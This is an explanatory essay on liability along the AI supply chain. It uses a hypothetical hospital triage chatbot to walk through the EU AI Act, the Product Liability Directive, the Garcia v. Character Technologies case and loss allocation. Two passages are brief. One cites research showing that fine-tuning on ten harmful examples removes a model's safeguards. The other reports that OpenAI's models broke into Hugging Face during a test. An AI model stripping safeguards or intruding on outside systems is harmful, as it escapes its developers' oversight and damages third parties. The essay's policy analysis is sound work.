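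The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so the chatbot would probably fall under its strictest rules. The software firm would have to manage risks, test accuracy and keep records. The hospital's main duties would be to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the quality of the data it enters, monitor the system and keep logs, and suspend it if a risk emerges. Most of these duties require the hospital to take care rather than achieve a particular result. The duty to suspend is stricter and applies as soon as the hospital has reason to think there may be a risk.

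Article 25 covers firms that change roles. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, the hospital would become a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it did any of the following:

1. It put its own name on the software firm's high-risk chatbot.
2. It substantially modified the chatbot.
3. It bought a general chatbot for some harmless purpose, such as answering questions about parking, and began to use it for triage.

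The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Since the amendment, this help includes technical documentation, a warning about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing where relevant. That is close to what a deployer most needs. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in a usage policy might be enough, and cautious suppliers have good reason to include it.

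Another paragraph of the article partly closes this gap by requiring anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the supplier will give. The duty applies to open-weight general-purpose models but not to other free and open-source components. The general exclusion in a supplier's policy doesn't cancel this duty, but a developer can still refuse to sell to firms that build high-risk products.

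*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels research centre CERRE, describes practical difficulties with these agreements. The software firm may rent the model through a cloud company and have no contract with the developer. An AI agent may consult a search engine while it works, and the search company won't know that its service has become part of a medical product. Schnurr fears that suppliers who find the duty vague or excessive will keep their products out of high-risk fields such as medicine. Apple and Microsoft, which would both receive such requests, supported the paper's series, but the two examples are hard to dispute.

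### When altering a model makes a firm its provider

The software firm fine-tunes the general model, which may make it a provider of the model too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says it becomes one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the firm has to document only its changes and the new training data. This guideline isn't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guideline.

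Almost no deployer will reach that threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the software firm fine-tunes a model of 100 billion parameters on 50,000 triage records of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times, it uses about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 37,000 times what the firm used.

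This spares small firms a lot of paperwork that they could not do well. But computing power is a poor measure of risk. Qi and colleagues undid a model's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples, which took far less computing power than training on the triage records would. A firm could remove the developer's main protection against misuse without becoming the provider of the altered model. It would still have a system provider's duties if its product counts as high-risk, but many products do not count as high-risk.

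A firm can also become a model's provider without altering the model. The European Commission (2025) considers the case of a developer outside the EU that has clearly ruled out use of its model on the EU market. If a software firm still builds that model into a chatbot for a European hospital, the firm counts as the model's provider.

### When the rules start

The high-risk rules were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives most of the current dates below.

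| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Model providers' duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

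The Act's duties on high-risk systems begin for the hospital in 2027, or possibly in 2028 if regulators treat the chatbot as a medical device that needs outside assessment. Either way, the hospital can run the chatbot for at least another year before those duties begin.

### The Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets regulators punish firms but doesn't compensate the patient, who would have to seek damages under other law, such as the EU's new Product Liability Directive. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that it treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers.

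The patient must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, courts consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product and how it can be expected to interact with other products. If the software firm advertises the chatbot as a triage service, a small disclaimer probably won't help the firm much.

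Makers of defective components are also liable. The software firm would be liable for the chatbot and the developer for the model inside it, and the patient could claim her full loss from either. A court can help her prove her case by ordering a firm to disclose documents. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and her claim is probably right. No firm can use a contract to escape liability to her.

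The developer still has a good defence in many cases, because a component maker isn't liable if the fault lies in the design of the product that contains the component. The developer can use this defence if the software firm set the threshold for "come in at once" too high, but not if the model plays down women's symptoms in every product that uses it. Courts would therefore have to separate use risk from model risk, which is difficult when both contributed.

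The hospital isn't a manufacturer, so the patient would have to sue it under national law, usually by proving negligence. The directive also doesn't cover lost money. ActuIA notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses. Nor does the directive address access risk, because a chip that does its arithmetic correctly isn't defective, whoever owns it and whatever they use it for. Chip designers and foundries therefore face little liability under it.

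In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with negligence claims by making it easier to show that a firm's fault caused the harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded its return. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook, although part of it doesn't yet apply. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wants a new law to cover testing and development too.

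Van Sparrentak's proposal addresses a gap. OpenAI was using its models itself, in a test, when they broke into Hugging Face, so Hugging Face had bought no product from it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how such incidents have intensified the debate about who is responsible for harm that occurs before a commercial release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

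### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important US test of a supplier's liability ended before trial. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

Google didn't run the app, but Garcia's lawyers argued that it had made a component of it. American law can hold a component's maker liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the final product and the integration made the product defective. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the claim proceed. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, lists the allegations she relied on, including that Google had invented and first built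 the underlying model and had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

The judge also had to decide whether a chatbot can be a product, since American product liability traditionally doesn't cover ideas or words. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025), she allowed claims about the app's design. She reasoned that even if the conversations did the harm, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The patient in the hospital's case could make a similar argument about a triage tool that lacks an alarm for chest pain.

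Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. It told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". Garcia's lawyer called the ruling historic. The ruling did not decide what Google had done, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the lawsuit and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case.

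Google's ties to Character.AI were unusually close. According to Fortune (2026), the families who sued claim that the founders developed the technology while working on Google's own conversational model, and left after Google refused to release a chatbot they had built. The participation argument would be much harder to make against a developer that only sells access through an API, and Garcia's lawyers would have to show that such a developer's model was itself defective.

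The rule on participation could also discourage useful help. If the developer sends engineers to adapt its model to triage, instead of just sending a manual, it takes part in the integration and increases its legal exposure. Monteverde's work on chip firms suggests that the hardest faults need that kind of close contact between engineers, so the law should at least not penalise a developer for helping to test a product's safety.

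### Three ways to place the loss

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That is plainly the hospital for losses caused by its night shift, and the software firm for losses caused by the chatbot's threshold. It is harder to decide who should bear the loss from a model fault. Suppose a fault in the general model causes an average of €100,000 of harm a year at each of 40 hospitals, each with its own triage product. Each software firm could add a check for €60,000, or the developer could retrain the model once for €1 million. The 40 checks would cost €2.4 million, so the developer is the cheapest avoider. But a court that hears one patient's case compares €60,000 with €1 million and may well put the loss on the software firm.

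Calabresi and Melamed (1972) suggested that when nobody knows who could avoid a loss most cheaply, it should fall on the party that can most cheaply correct a mistaken allocation by bargaining. The software firm seems the obvious candidate because it has contracts with both the developer and the hospital, but this would work only if the developer were willing to bargain. A firm that pays €15,000 a year can't persuade a developer to spend €1 million, and the 40 software firms may not know that they share the problem.

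Joint liability avoids the need to choose a single liable firm. The patient can collect the whole €2 million from any responsible firm, and the firms then divide it among themselves. If a court holds the developer 50% responsible, the software firm 30% and the hospital 20%, they owe €1 million, €600,000 and €400,000. The Product Liability Directive treats the manufacturer and the component maker in roughly this way. Joint liability suits faults that arise from the interaction of several firms' work, because no firm can avoid liability by blaming another. The drawback is that firms spend money arguing over percentages, and the firm with the most evidence about the model also has the best lawyers.

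Under the remaining approach, a single firm compensates the patient and then recovers the money from the others. Nvidia did much the same when it paid for the failing laptop chips and sought reimbursement from its suppliers. International treaties on nuclear accidents go further and make the plant's operator liable even if a supplier caused the accident. For the chatbot, the hospital is the natural choice because the patient knows where it is, it has insurance, and it could demand better evidence from the software firm before buying. But the hospital's claim against the software firm would be capped at €80,000, so this approach would put pressure on the developer only if the law also voided such caps for injuries.

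### When the responsible firm can't pay

Small firms weaken all three approaches. Suppose the software firm has €200,000 in assets and no insurance. Better testing would cost €30,000 and reduce the yearly chance of a €2 million accident from 6% to 1%, which prevents €100,000 of harm on average. But the firm can't lose more than €200,000, so the testing saves it only €10,000 on average. It will skip the testing even if a court correctly identifies it as the cheapest avoider.

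Joint liability does more to protect the patient than to change the software firm's behaviour. The firm can pay only €200,000 of its €600,000 share. If each defendant were liable only for its own share, the patient would lose the other €400,000. With joint liability, she can collect it from the developer or the hospital. The developer would then have a reason to check its customers, and might ask for proof of insurance before it allowed medical use. It might also ban medical use, and hospitals would lose some useful products. Many American states have limited joint liability because it makes wealthy defendants pay for others' faults.

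If only the software firm were liable to the patient, she would get €200,000 and the firm would close. If only the hospital were liable, she would get full compensation, but the hospital would have nobody worth suing to recover the money. The directive allows a manufacturer to waive its right to recover from a small software company whose component it uses. That helps small suppliers find customers, but it leaves the manufacturer with their share of the loss. An indemnity that passes a large developer's losses down the supply chain to the software firm also protects the developer less than it appears to, because it is worth very little once the software firm is bankrupt.

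A software firm that builds on an open-weight model from a foreign developer may also have nobody it can realistically recover its losses from. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which leaves a firm that builds such software into a product liable for its defects.

Compulsory insurance would restore some of the lost incentive. An insurer that covered the full €2 million would expect to pay €120,000 a year without the better testing and €20,000 with it. If its premiums reflected the difference, the software firm would save €100,000 in premiums by spending €30,000 on the testing. Partly for this reason, the treaties on nuclear accidents require operators to carry insurance or similar cover.

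Insurers have so far been wary of AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. To set a fair premium, an insurer would need to know how often the chatbot misjudges chest pain and whether better testing changes that. The software firm doesn't know that error rate for certain, and the developer, which could help to measure it, has no contract with the insurer.
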